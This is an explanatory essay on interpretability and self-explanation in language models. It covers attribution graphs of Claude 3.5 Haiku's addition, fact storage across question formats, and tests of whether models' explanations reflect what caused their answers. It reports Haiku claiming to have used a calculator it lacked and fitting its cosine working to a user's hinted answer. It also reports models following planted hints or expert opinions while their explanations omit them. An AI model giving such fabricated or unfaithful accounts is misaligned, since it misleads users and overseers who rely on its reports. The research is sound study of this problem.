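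In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether training on instructions can teach a model to follow them. Their results partly support Zhang, since training a model to predict the text of an instruction did not by itself teach the behaviour. They then trained a model in two stages. In the first, it saw the code of some Python functions along with worked examples of running them. In the second, it saw only the code of new functions. Afterwards it could often run the new functions on given inputs without the code in its prompt. For Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, training on the code of one function was as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples.

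The models were still less reliable than when the prompt included the code. But both stages can use ordinary next-token prediction, so that objective does not prevent a model from connecting instructions with execution. Whether a model connects them depends on the mixture and order of the training text.

### Whether scale can help

Zhang's own multiplication tests make it hard to accept Zhang's claim that the problem is "not a limitation of scale, training data, or prompting techniques". The models first had to multiply two numbers directly, without tools or written steps, and then to follow a correct breakdown into steps. The table shows how often they got the final answer right.

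| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit numbers, directly | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 5-digit numbers, with steps | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| 10-digit numbers, directly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10-digit numbers, with steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test the effect of size. But Zhang's explanation is supposed to apply to all three, and their scores on the same task range from 5% to 100%. The failures on 10-digit numbers show that every model had a limit at the time, but they don't show that the limit is fixed. Cook and colleagues found that larger models were better at carrying out instructions that had appeared in their training.

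Zhang also cites a proof that a transformer that writes out T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. The strict theoretical limits therefore apply to answers given in a single pass. Zhang reasonably describes written steps as a workaround, but a model that uses them successfully is still carrying out the procedure.

### One fact in six formats

A better test of separate machinery uses facts, which are simpler than procedures. A database stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France once, and every query reads the same entry. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models work this way. They asked for each of 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments that musicians play, in six formats: completing a sentence, filling a blank, answering an open question, picking the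 right option, picking the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false.

They first looked at when each fact appeared during training, using saved copies of OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, two open models. If every format reads from one store, then a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it has learned to handle. Elhelo and colleagues refer to this as co-emergence and express it as

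E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

E(f, t) is the first saved copy of the model that reliably retrieves fact f in format t. E(f, other) is the first that retrieves it in any other format, and E(t) is the first that retrieves at least a quarter of the facts in format t. For example, the 7B model reached that level in multiple choice after 99,000 training steps. If it could fill in "Paris" at step 80,000, it should have been able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

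The prediction failed for 47.9% of 1,031 fact-format pairs in the 7B model and 50.3% of 1,074 pairs in the 32B model. A fact counted as reliably retrieved if the model's average probability for the right answer, corrected for guessing, exceeded 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the failure rate was 49.2% for the 7B model but 33.5% for the 32B model, though fewer pairs qualified for the test.

These percentages do not measure the share of facts the models store separately. When a format first counts as learned, the model may be retrieving only about a quarter of the facts in it. Many of the others will miss the deadline because the model is still improving at the format, even if the facts are in a shared store. A fact the model first retrieves one copy after the deadline counts as a failure, just like one it never retrieves.

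The direction of the failures suggests another partial explanation, which is that the model has a single store of facts but holds some more firmly than others. Excluding true-or-false statements as the target format, facts from the three open-ended formats appeared in other formats on time in 40% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 42% for facts from the two multiple-choice formats. A weak association may be enough to pick Paris from a list but not to produce the word unprompted.

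Elhelo and colleagues also analysed the variation in the final 7B model's log probabilities. The particular combination of fact and format explained 23% of it, more than would be expected if the model used one shared store of facts for all formats. But the fact alone explained 35%, so a good deal of what makes a fact easy or hard for the model carries over from one format to another.

### Switching off one fact in one format

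Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of a model that support a given fact in a given format. They worked with two OLMo 2 and two Gemma 2 models. For each pair they trained a mask, which is a set of on-off switches for all the attention heads and MLP neurons. The training minimised

L = L(necessity) + L(sufficiency) + L(specificity) + β × L(sparsity)

where β sets the weight of the last term. The table explains the four terms for an open question about the capital of France.

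| Term | What it requires of the chosen parts |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Switching them off makes the model lose "Paris" |
| Sufficiency | If meaningless letters replace "France" in the prompt, copying in these parts' activations from a normal run brings "Paris" back |
| Specificity | Neither change affects other capitals in open questions, or Paris in other formats |
| Sparsity | There are as few of them as possible |

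The representative results concern countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B. Switching off the chosen parts reduced accuracy on the targeted pair by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. Copying the activations back restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless letters. All these figures come from wordings that Elhelo and colleagues had kept out of the mask training. The largest model, Gemma-2-27B, showed the same pattern, with reductions of 10% to 93%.

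They argue that this rules out a shared store with a separate reader for each format. In that design, damaging the store should remove Paris from every format, and damaging a reader should remove every capital from one format, but they found neither effect. Their conclusion resembles the hypothesis that networks can split one concept into redundant pieces. A developer who deletes a fact by targeting open questions may therefore leave it intact in multiple choice.

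However, the specificity term penalises a mask for causing the two kinds of damage that masking a shared store would cause, so the search would avoid such a store if one existed. The experiment therefore shows that models have parts specific to one fact in one format, but not that they lack shared parts.

Elhelo and colleagues partly addressed this concern. In the main experiment, they did not allow two masks for the same fact to share any part. When they dropped this rule, the masks' neurons still overlapped by only 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 (no common parts) to 1 (identical masks). But they kept the specificity term, which discouraged sharing, and the overlap was still about 12 times the 0.004 they found for random sets of neurons from the same layers.

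The sufficiency test has a separate weakness, which is that the copied activations come from a normal run and so contain whatever earlier parts of the network had already computed. A shared store could have retrieved "Paris", and the chosen neurons could only have passed it on. Elhelo and colleagues reply that a part which passes on only one fact in only one format already encodes that fact. That may be a fair definition of storage, but internal understanding only requires different uses of an idea to draw on something in common. A shared store with many specialised relays would meet that requirement.

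### Small overlaps and similar functions

A search that does not discourage sharing can also find little overlap. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared the circuits for ten main tasks in five models. A circuit is a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance on a task when all other connections carry activations from a contrasting prompt. Five tasks tested formal competence (grammar and word forms), such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The other five tested functional competence, such as recalling a capital or keeping track of which box holds an apple. Mahowald and colleagues had suggested that models might work better if they separated these abilities, as the human brain does.

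The typical overlap between two circuits was only 0.11. Pairs of formal tasks overlapped slightly more (0.15), but formal tasks did not share a distinct region. Even two grammar tasks normally had low overlap, so low overlap alone doesn't show that two abilities are separate. These overlaps are still well above chance. Two random circuits that each contained 3% of a model's connections, about the size of the largest circuits in the study, would have an overlap of about 0.015.

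Hanna and colleagues then ran each task using only another task's circuit. On a scale where 1 is full performance, formal circuits typically scored 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits 0.14 on other functional tasks. When circuits were tested on tasks of the other type, the typical scores were 0.01 and 0.05. All of these scores are low, but the formal tasks formed a separate cluster, and the division was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or single neurons. Two circuits can therefore share few parts and still do partly similar work. The same could be true of Elhelo and colleagues' masks, which overlap only slightly.

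The two studies also disable parts differently. Elhelo and colleagues set activations to zero. Hanna and colleagues warn that zero is an unusual value for most parts of a network, so using it can cause damage unrelated to what the part does. This is less of a worry when the damage is limited to one fact in one format, because general disruption should affect other facts or formats too.

Neither study compares explaining a concept with applying it. All six formats in Elhelo and colleagues' experiment test recall of the same simple fact, and the mask experiments used only facts that the model recalled reliably in every format. If models store even a capital city partly by format, they may well store the definition of a haiku partly apart from the ability to write one. But this may not follow, because a model can easily memorise a capital separately for each format, while training is more likely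 to produce one reusable mechanism for a rule that covers thousands of poems.

There is some evidence of a split between two procedures, calculating and checking. *The Validation Gap* (2025) reports that models can calculate sums but struggle to detect certain errors in worked solutions. Their error detection depends heavily on a few attention heads that check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. This check could miss a wrong result repeated throughout the solution, even if the model would have calculated the sum correctly itself.

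### Chain of thought as a connection

Elhelo and colleagues repeated the test with the same parts switched off, but prompted the models to reason step by step before answering. The table shows how much accuracy Gemma-2-9B lost on questions about which country a landmark is in.

| Parts switched off | Answering directly | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the format of the question | 20% to 72% | 12% to 30% |
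| Those for whichever other format did most damage | At most 8% | 11% to 31% |

Reasoning recovered much of the loss, but it also made the model more dependent on parts used for other formats. Plausibly, a model that can no longer pick Egypt from a list first writes "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt", using the parts that complete sentences, and then matches the written word to the options. The text would then link parts of the network that are poorly connected internally. Elhelo and colleagues chose facts that the models already knew in every format, so the experiment doesn't show how often reasoning helps with a fact that a model could never retrieve in the question's format.

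Something similar may explain why Claude compared the decimals correctly in its worked example, and why its accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from 10.5% to 100% when it had steps to follow. GPT-4o benefited much less. It got at least 95% of the individual steps right on the same problems, but in 19 cases out of 20 it made a mistake when adding up the results.

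## How models say they calculate and how they calculate

To check a statement such as "I carried the 1", researchers have to find out how the model did the sum. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a partial account of how its lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. They traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59, then asked it how it had got the answer, and it described a different method.

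### How an attribution graph works

A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, switch on rarely and often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. If y is the output of the MLP in one layer and ŷ is the imitation, the training minimises

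Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where the sum runs over the layers and λ sets how strongly the training favours having few features active at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the features for the MLPs. The features imitate the MLPs imperfectly, with a normalised error of about 22% for Haiku, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever the features missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

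An attribution graph is a map of how the corrected model produces one particular token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight of its connection to t on that prompt. If the feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to the feature for "6 plus 9", the arrow is worth 3. The second feature switches on if its incoming arrows add up to enough. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential nodes, and the researchers group and label the important ones by hand.

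Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers set a group of features in the original model to the negative of its usual value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another with the effect of switching off the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but any single graph could still be substantially wrong.

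### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two main paths in Haiku's graph for this sum, which run in parallel and meet just before the answer.

| Features | Path for the size of the sum | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| For each number | Roughly how big it is | Ends in 6; ends in 9 |
| For the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
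| For the result | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The estimate of 92 is off by three, but it still leads to the right answer because 95 is the closest number ending in 5. Once the last digit is known, any estimate off by less than five is enough to identify the answer.

The middle row of the table is there because of a limit on what one feature can compute. A feature adds up its inputs before it switches on, so its total input for a + b is one amount that depends on a plus another that depends on b. If p is this total, then

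p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

Suppose a feature is meant to detect every pair that makes 5, so that p is positive for both pairs on the left. Then p must also be positive for at least one pair on the right, so the feature will switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step with features for particular combinations, which work like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise.

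When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit and giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for "ends in 9" didn't follow the same pattern, since it produced 91 and 6 + 6 ends in 2. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in a conversation, telling it to answer in one word. After it answered 95, they asked how it got that. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9.

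Haiku's explanation is correct arithmetic. Six and nine make 15, which leaves a 5 and carries a 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. The same method works for every such sum. But the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum, and these only partly match the explanation. Haiku had combined the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, so that part of its account is roughly true. However, the tens digit in the graph comes from a rough sum of the two whole numbers, without first checking whether the ones digits add up to ten or more, as the school method requires.

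The suppression results are weaker evidence against a carry than they look. If the 6 had turned into a 9, the school method would also have given 98, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 as well. A better test would replace the "6 plus 9" features with a pair that doesn't carry, such as "1 plus 2". A model that needed the carry should then answer 83, while one with a separate estimate near 92 should answer 93. Ameisen and colleagues report that suppressing the last-digit features left the size features mostly intact, which favours a separate estimate. However, Lindsey and colleagues explain that their intervention method forces some features to match the graph's predictions, so this result is not fully independent of the graph. Earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, which Ameisen and colleagues cite, provides better support. They examined ordinary neurons instead of trained features and also found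 a mixture of rough sizes and remainders.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify Haiku's account as "lossy, not false", meaning it leaves something out. This seems too generous, because the account also adds a step the graph does not contain. They also discuss the account as a chain of thought, but Haiku wrote it after the answer, so the answer cannot have depended on it.

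The same explanation could be more accurate if another model gave it. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 8B handles the digit positions in largely separate circuits and probably deals with carries elsewhere, which is at least closer to the method taught in school.

### A square root and two cosines

In three other examples from Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku wrote out its working before the final answer, so the working could have helped produce it.

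| Problem | What Haiku wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Needs √0.64 | It used the square root of 64, which is 8 | Features for the square root of 64 led to the result |
| Needs cos(23423) | It used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Needs 5 × cos(23423), and the user says they got 4 | The cosine is 0.8, and 5 × 0.8 is 4 | The 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5 |

Haiku had no calculator, so its claim to have used one is false regardless of what the graph shows. The graph was needed only to check whether the model had worked out the cosine some other way. Lindsey and colleagues think it was guessing, but they can't rule out a calculation that their features didn't capture. The model may also have favoured likely digits, since the cosine of a random large number is most often near 1 or −1.

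The hinted case has stronger support. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Haiku away from 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the user's suggested answer, and Haiku's working consistently arrived at the new one. When they changed the suggested answer in the square-root problem, Haiku always found that the root of 64 is 8 and finished with the right answer, despite some second-guessing. Changing the suggested answer requires no access to the model's internals, and it is enough to show that the stated value of the cosine depended on the hint. The graph adds that Haiku got this value by dividing the suggested answer by 5. In radians, the cosine is about 0.755, close enough to 0.8 that a reader could easily miss that Haiku made the value up.

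The graph does not show why Haiku used the hint, because it treats the attention patterns as given. A later extension on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds attention to the graphs. The evidence is also limited to one example of each kind, which the researchers chose with a good idea of what they would find. These examples show that Haiku's working can be faithful, empty or fitted to a hint, but not how often each happens.

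### Why a model might describe a method it did not use

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from human text, where most explanations involve carrying the one, but had to develop its own method of adding during training. Hardly any text describes how to add 36 and 59 inside a transformer in a single pass. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) supports part of this account, concluding that a model can develop an internal procedure without having seen it spelled out.

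The account is plausible but untested. The graph from the conversation starts at the answer, "95", not at any word of the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a self-explanation is another computation, which may or may not use whatever produced the answer. Haiku could have used its size estimate while writing the explanation, for example to check the total, without mentioning it.

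A next step is to draw a graph for the word "carried". If the proposed cause is right, the arrows should come mainly from the digits in the question and from features for school arithmetic, with little from the earlier estimate. But a graph showing little or no influence from the earlier calculation would be hard to trust, because the explanation would draw on that calculation through attention, which the method does not capture.

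A training experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same bare sums but different explanations, one set using carrying and the other rounding up and correcting, so that 36 + 59 becomes 36 + 60 − 1. If the copies explained themselves differently but calculated the same way, that would confirm the proposed cause for that model. They might also calculate differently, since Cook and colleagues found that models can learn to carry out procedures they have only read. In that case, the mismatch in Haiku would need another explanation.

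If the cause is right, the mismatch is not inevitable, because developers could train a model on accurate descriptions of its own methods.

### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that some of the visible mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools.

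The replacement model might make a sequential method of addition, such as carrying digits, look like parallel paths. Each of its features can write to all later layers at once, so it can compress a chain of steps into one. On a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that a layer-by-layer version of the tool showed a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. They accept that this can hide the real order of events.

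This objection makes the claim that Haiku did not carry less certain than the claim that it used a rough estimate. Suppressing the features for the estimate affects the real model, so the estimate is unlikely to be an artefact. Haiku's account leaves the estimate out, so anyone defending the account as complete would have to argue that the estimate plays no important part in producing 95.

Outside groups have since used the method. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied it to GPT-2 Small, an old open model, on a number-comparison task. It found interpretable features but also some differences from earlier methods' results. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list versions for several small open models. These efforts make the tool easier to check, but they did not repeat the comparison with a model's own explanation of how it adds.

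### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have known for decades that people can give wrong accounts of their own thinking. *Stranger than Fiction* describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but didn't mention its position when asked for their reasons.

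Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people answer such questions from a theory about what usually causes what. Someone who says she chose the stockings for their quality is naming a plausible cause rather than remembering how she chose. On this view, a report is right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. The theory fits Haiku well, since carrying is the most plausible way to add two numbers. It would also explain why the account of the square root was correct, if the actual method happened to be the usual one.

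Addition is an awkward example for the comparison, though, because Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, give the steps of mental arithmetic as a standard example of something people can report. Their experiments, with 1,144 people, also suggest that Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films and then said how much each of nine attributes had mattered to them. The average correlation between their answers and the weights that best predicted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Observers who saw all the choices were less accurate, so the participants were probably not just inferring their answers from their own behaviour.

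People's reports are less reliable for the smallest steps. Psychologists still dispute whether adults remember that 3 + 4 is 7 or count up to it very fast, and Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) defend the counting theory in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*. If introspection were reliable here, asking people could have settled the dispute. But reports about small sums do carry some information. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reviews experiments in which participants checked sums such as 7 + 4 = 12. When they had to do another task as well, fewer said that they had counted and more said that they had remembered the answer. This shift helped explain why the extra task did not harm their performance.

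Nobody has shown that Haiku's accounts vary with its methods in this way. People also misreport their methods, which is a good reason not to treat one wrong report as a defect unique to machines. The report is still wrong, though, and a person who had estimated 92 and then fixed the last digit could normally say so.

### Justifying an answer and tracing its cause

Someone who asks how you got 95 may want to know whether 95 is right. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) argues that people usually want an explanation to give reasons that would make the answer sensible, not a list of the activations behind it. People don't report the activity of their neurons either. By this standard, Haiku's reply is good because it proves the answer in one line that anyone can check.

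Choi is right that a justification is often more useful, but Haiku could also have given a short, roughly true account of its calculation without listing activations. It could have said that it estimated the total at a little over 90 and separately worked out that it ended in 5, instead of describing school arithmetic. Such an account fits Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which requires the important causes and how they fit together, but not every internal step. Haiku also wrote in the first person and the past tense, so most readers would take its reply as a report of what it did. "You can check it by carrying the 1" would have justified the answer without making a false claim.

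The defence does not apply to the cosine calculations. A claim to have used a calculator is no reason to believe an answer if the model didn't use one, and a value chosen to produce the user's 4 is not evidence that 4 is correct. Haiku's explanation of its addition is harmless because it happens to be a valid proof, but someone who relied on the cosine working would be misled about the mathematics as well as the model.

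### Does the wrong report count against understanding addition?

A bookkeeper who adds by rounding but teaches her children to carry understands addition. If she says she carried when she didn't, she is wrong only about the method she used. Haiku's report is likewise a mistake about its own processing, and it doesn't show how well the model understands addition.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of citations, Haiku predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which requires adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A table of memorised sums would not obviously help with a citation, so this is evidence for some understanding. Internal understanding in the sense used here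 depends on whether explanations of addition also use this feature, which is unknown.

Haiku's method of adding may be a bigger limitation than its inaccurate account of that method. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but combining an estimate with the last digit works only if the estimate is off by less than five, which is easy for a total below 200 and very hard for one near two million. Haiku may well have other paths for longer numbers. If it has only these two paths, its explanation describes a more general method than the one it uses, and it could add long numbers reliably only by writing the steps down.

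Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied written and unwritten carrying in Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on sums of two, four and six digits. Probes could decode the carries from the model's activations, but changing them there did not reliably change the answer. In 64 pairs of sums where swapping a carry should alter exactly one digit, one swapping method produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model, and another never did. The model may not have used these carries to compute its answers, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place.

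Written carries had clearer effects. On problems the fully trained model finished both with and without writing out its working, it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it did. Blocking its access to written steps about carrying disrupted what followed more than blocking random steps did. A version from an earlier stage of training was about as sensitive to these steps but had no comparable gain in accuracy, so a model can depend on written carries without using them well. Still, when Olmo writes "carry the 1" before its answer, the words can be part of the calculation, whereas Haiku wrote them after it had finished calculating.

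Dalton did not ask Olmo how it had added, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison between a model's explanation and its internal calculation on a newer model. The results would now be harder to interpret. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a report counts as introspection only if it depends on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain. Training text could also explain a report, because a recent model may have read about Haiku's two paths. If it said that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit, it could be repeating what researchers wrote about Haiku, just as Haiku probably repeated what people write about carrying.

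## Testing whether an explanation draws on the causes of the answer

Haiku could have used just the question and its answer to make up its story about carrying, as could anyone else who read the conversation. *What Would Falsify It?* is about what evidence would show that a self-explanation draws on what produced the answer. Reading the explanation doesn't settle this, because a cause it doesn't mention may still have shaped its wording.

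### An expert's wrong opinion

In the paper, Arshia Eftekharizadeh investigated this by adding a possible cause of wrong answers to the prompt. The models answered multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Above each question, Eftekharizadeh placed a sentence stating that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was, for example, (C). The expert was always wrong. After a model answered, Eftekharizadeh asked "Why did you choose (C)? Because" and let it finish the sentence.

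Each model answered the same 2,116 questions with and without an expert's opinion. The table shows how much more often the model chose the expert's option when the opinion was included, and how often its explanation gave that opinion as a reason.

| Model | Increase in choosing the expert's option | Explanations that cite the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
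| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

The opinion clearly caused most of these wrong answers, but the explanations almost never gave it as a reason. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in only 3.1% of cases when it followed the opinion, compared with 16.7% when it resisted the opinion.

The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Eftekharizadeh cut the explanations off after 48 tokens, or one or two sentences, and any later mention of the expert was not counted. A careful search found eight mentions that the automatic count had missed, seven of which were cut off just before the word for the expert.

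### A control for each kind of evidence

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether an explanation that doesn't mention the expert's opinion still used it. Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual kinds of evidence are weaker than they look, because each can appear even when the explanation doesn't use the cause of the answer. The table shows the control that each kind needs.

| Evidence that the explanation used the opinion | How it can mislead | Control |
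|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the model carry most of the opinion's effect on the explanation | Those parts may matter for any fluent text | Other parts of the same type and layer |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activations might change it | Activations from a run where the expert named another option |
| The activations contain a direction that shows which option the expert named | The model may store this and never use it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

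Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations instead from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from disturbing the model, not from what the copied activations contained.

The standard therefore counts only the excess over the control:

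specific effect = effect of the real edit − effect of the control edit

The control must use the same procedure at the same place in the network but carry no information about the cause. Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules before looking at the test data. To pass, the real edit must have an effect distinguishable from zero, and the control must reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The control's effect must also be close to zero.

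Llama-3.2-3B shows why the control with scrambled labels matters. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in its activations that identified the expert's option on new questions with an R² of about 0.95. Erasing that direction at the point where the model answers shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first token 0.28% as much as changing the expert's opinion did. The confidence interval excluded zero, and the effect was larger than that of a random direction with similar statistics. But directions fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's opinion, produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so the result failed the control and doesn't show that the explanation used the opinion.

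Eftekharizadeh concludes only that nobody has established a link in these models, and even that gives the experiment too much credit. Before any control, the effect was about a quarter of 1% of the effect of changing the opinion. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt, and the model could read it again while writing the explanation, so erasing one direction at one token could not have removed that information. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet the standard for one type of edit, but the real edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled one, which could account for its larger effect. The study is much more useful for working out what would count as evidence than for learning how models explain themselves.

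### Hints in written reasoning

Most evidence on unmentioned causes comes from text alone. In the best-known study, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped an answer into the prompt and checked whether reasoning models acknowledged it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In an earlier study, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often gave wrong answers because they followed this pattern, but their reasoning never mentioned it.

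These percentages are well above those in the expert study, but the two aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues looked at chains of thought, which can influence the answer, at least until the model settles on one, whereas Eftekharizadeh looked at explanations that much smaller models wrote after answering.

Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A model may leave out a hint because it worked through the problem and reached the same answer, or because the user, who wrote the hint, already knows about it. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. That seems right for someone checking a medical recommendation, because the factor missing from the explanation could be the one that made the recommendation wrong.

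Hint tests are also limited to causes that researchers thought to plant. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) instead tests the factors that a model itself cites. It covers eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on a recommendation task and a prompt-monitoring task. A cited factor is necessary if changing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it preserves the output. Factors that models ranked first scored higher than those they ranked lower, so the rankings carried some information. However, stronger changes to the input raised the necessity scores, so a high necessity score partly reflects the strength of the change.

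*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a related problem for all tests of this kind. Removing a comma can change a model's output, and the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. So a changed answer doesn't prove that the altered factor mattered unless the researchers also measure how often the answer changes after trivial edits or on repeated runs.

### Whether an explanation is sufficient for the answer

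In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) propose a test that needs no planted hint. It measures sufficiency, meaning whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the output. Suppose a model flags a card payment as fraud and explains that the amount was high and the shop was far from the cardholder's home. The test, called SCSuff, has four steps:

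1. The model gives its output for the original payment and explains it.
2. The same model reads only the explanation and writes other payments that it could apply to.
3. The model judges each new payment.
4. The researchers compare these judgements with the original one.

If the model flags all the new payments, the explanation was sufficient. If it flags only half of them, something else about the original payment must have mattered, perhaps the time of day.

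The result depends on which alternative inputs the test includes. The explanation may look sufficient if every payment in the test takes place at three in the morning, but may fail if the times vary. Nguyen and colleagues state this as a theorem in their conference slides: if a model's output can vary among inputs that share an explanation, that explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. They let the model write the alternatives because these show what the model takes the explanation to cover. This should favour the model, since the test relies on the model's own interpretation of its explanation.

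Even so, they found that explanations were generally insufficient. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or how uncertain its output was. Where both tests applied, the sufficiency scores agreed with the scores from planted changes. The highest and lowest sufficiency scores could be predicted from the model's activations.

A low score could also occur because the model is bad at writing alternatives, so that some of the new payments don't fit the explanation and are judged differently. Ordinary human explanations would probably score low too. Someone who says she took an umbrella because it was raining doesn't add that she was walking, though she would have left it at home if she had been driving.

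A high SCSuff score does not show that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Haiku's account of carrying would easily score high. Any two-digit sum whose ones digits are 6 and 9 and whose tens digits are 3 and 5 comes to 95, so the explanation is sufficient for the answer even though it misdescribes the model's method. SCSuff can detect when an explanation leaves out something about the input, but not when it gives a false account of the method.

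### Insufficient explanations can still be useful

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable results. It tests whether reading a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's answer to a related question. Explanations from every model tested raised the predictor's accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This reduced the number of errors it made by 11.0% to 36.5%.

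This is compatible with the SCSuff results, because an explanation can mention some of what mattered and omit the rest. Even the best explanations left nearly two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Some explanations were actively misleading. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders in a dilemma about whether to swerve, one model made a choice that contradicted its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

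The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations improved steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models but found no clear trend among proprietary models. It suggests that very weak models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of ability. If so, a study's findings about size will depend on which models it includes.

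Results are also mixed for counterfactual explanations, in which a model says what change to the input would have changed its answer. For a rejected loan application, the change might be a higher income. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tended to suggest changes so large that they were bound to work, so an applicant would not learn how much income would have been enough. When the suggested changes were small, they often failed to alter the model's decision. The models did not check on their own what they would answer after the change, and telling them to check did not significantly help.

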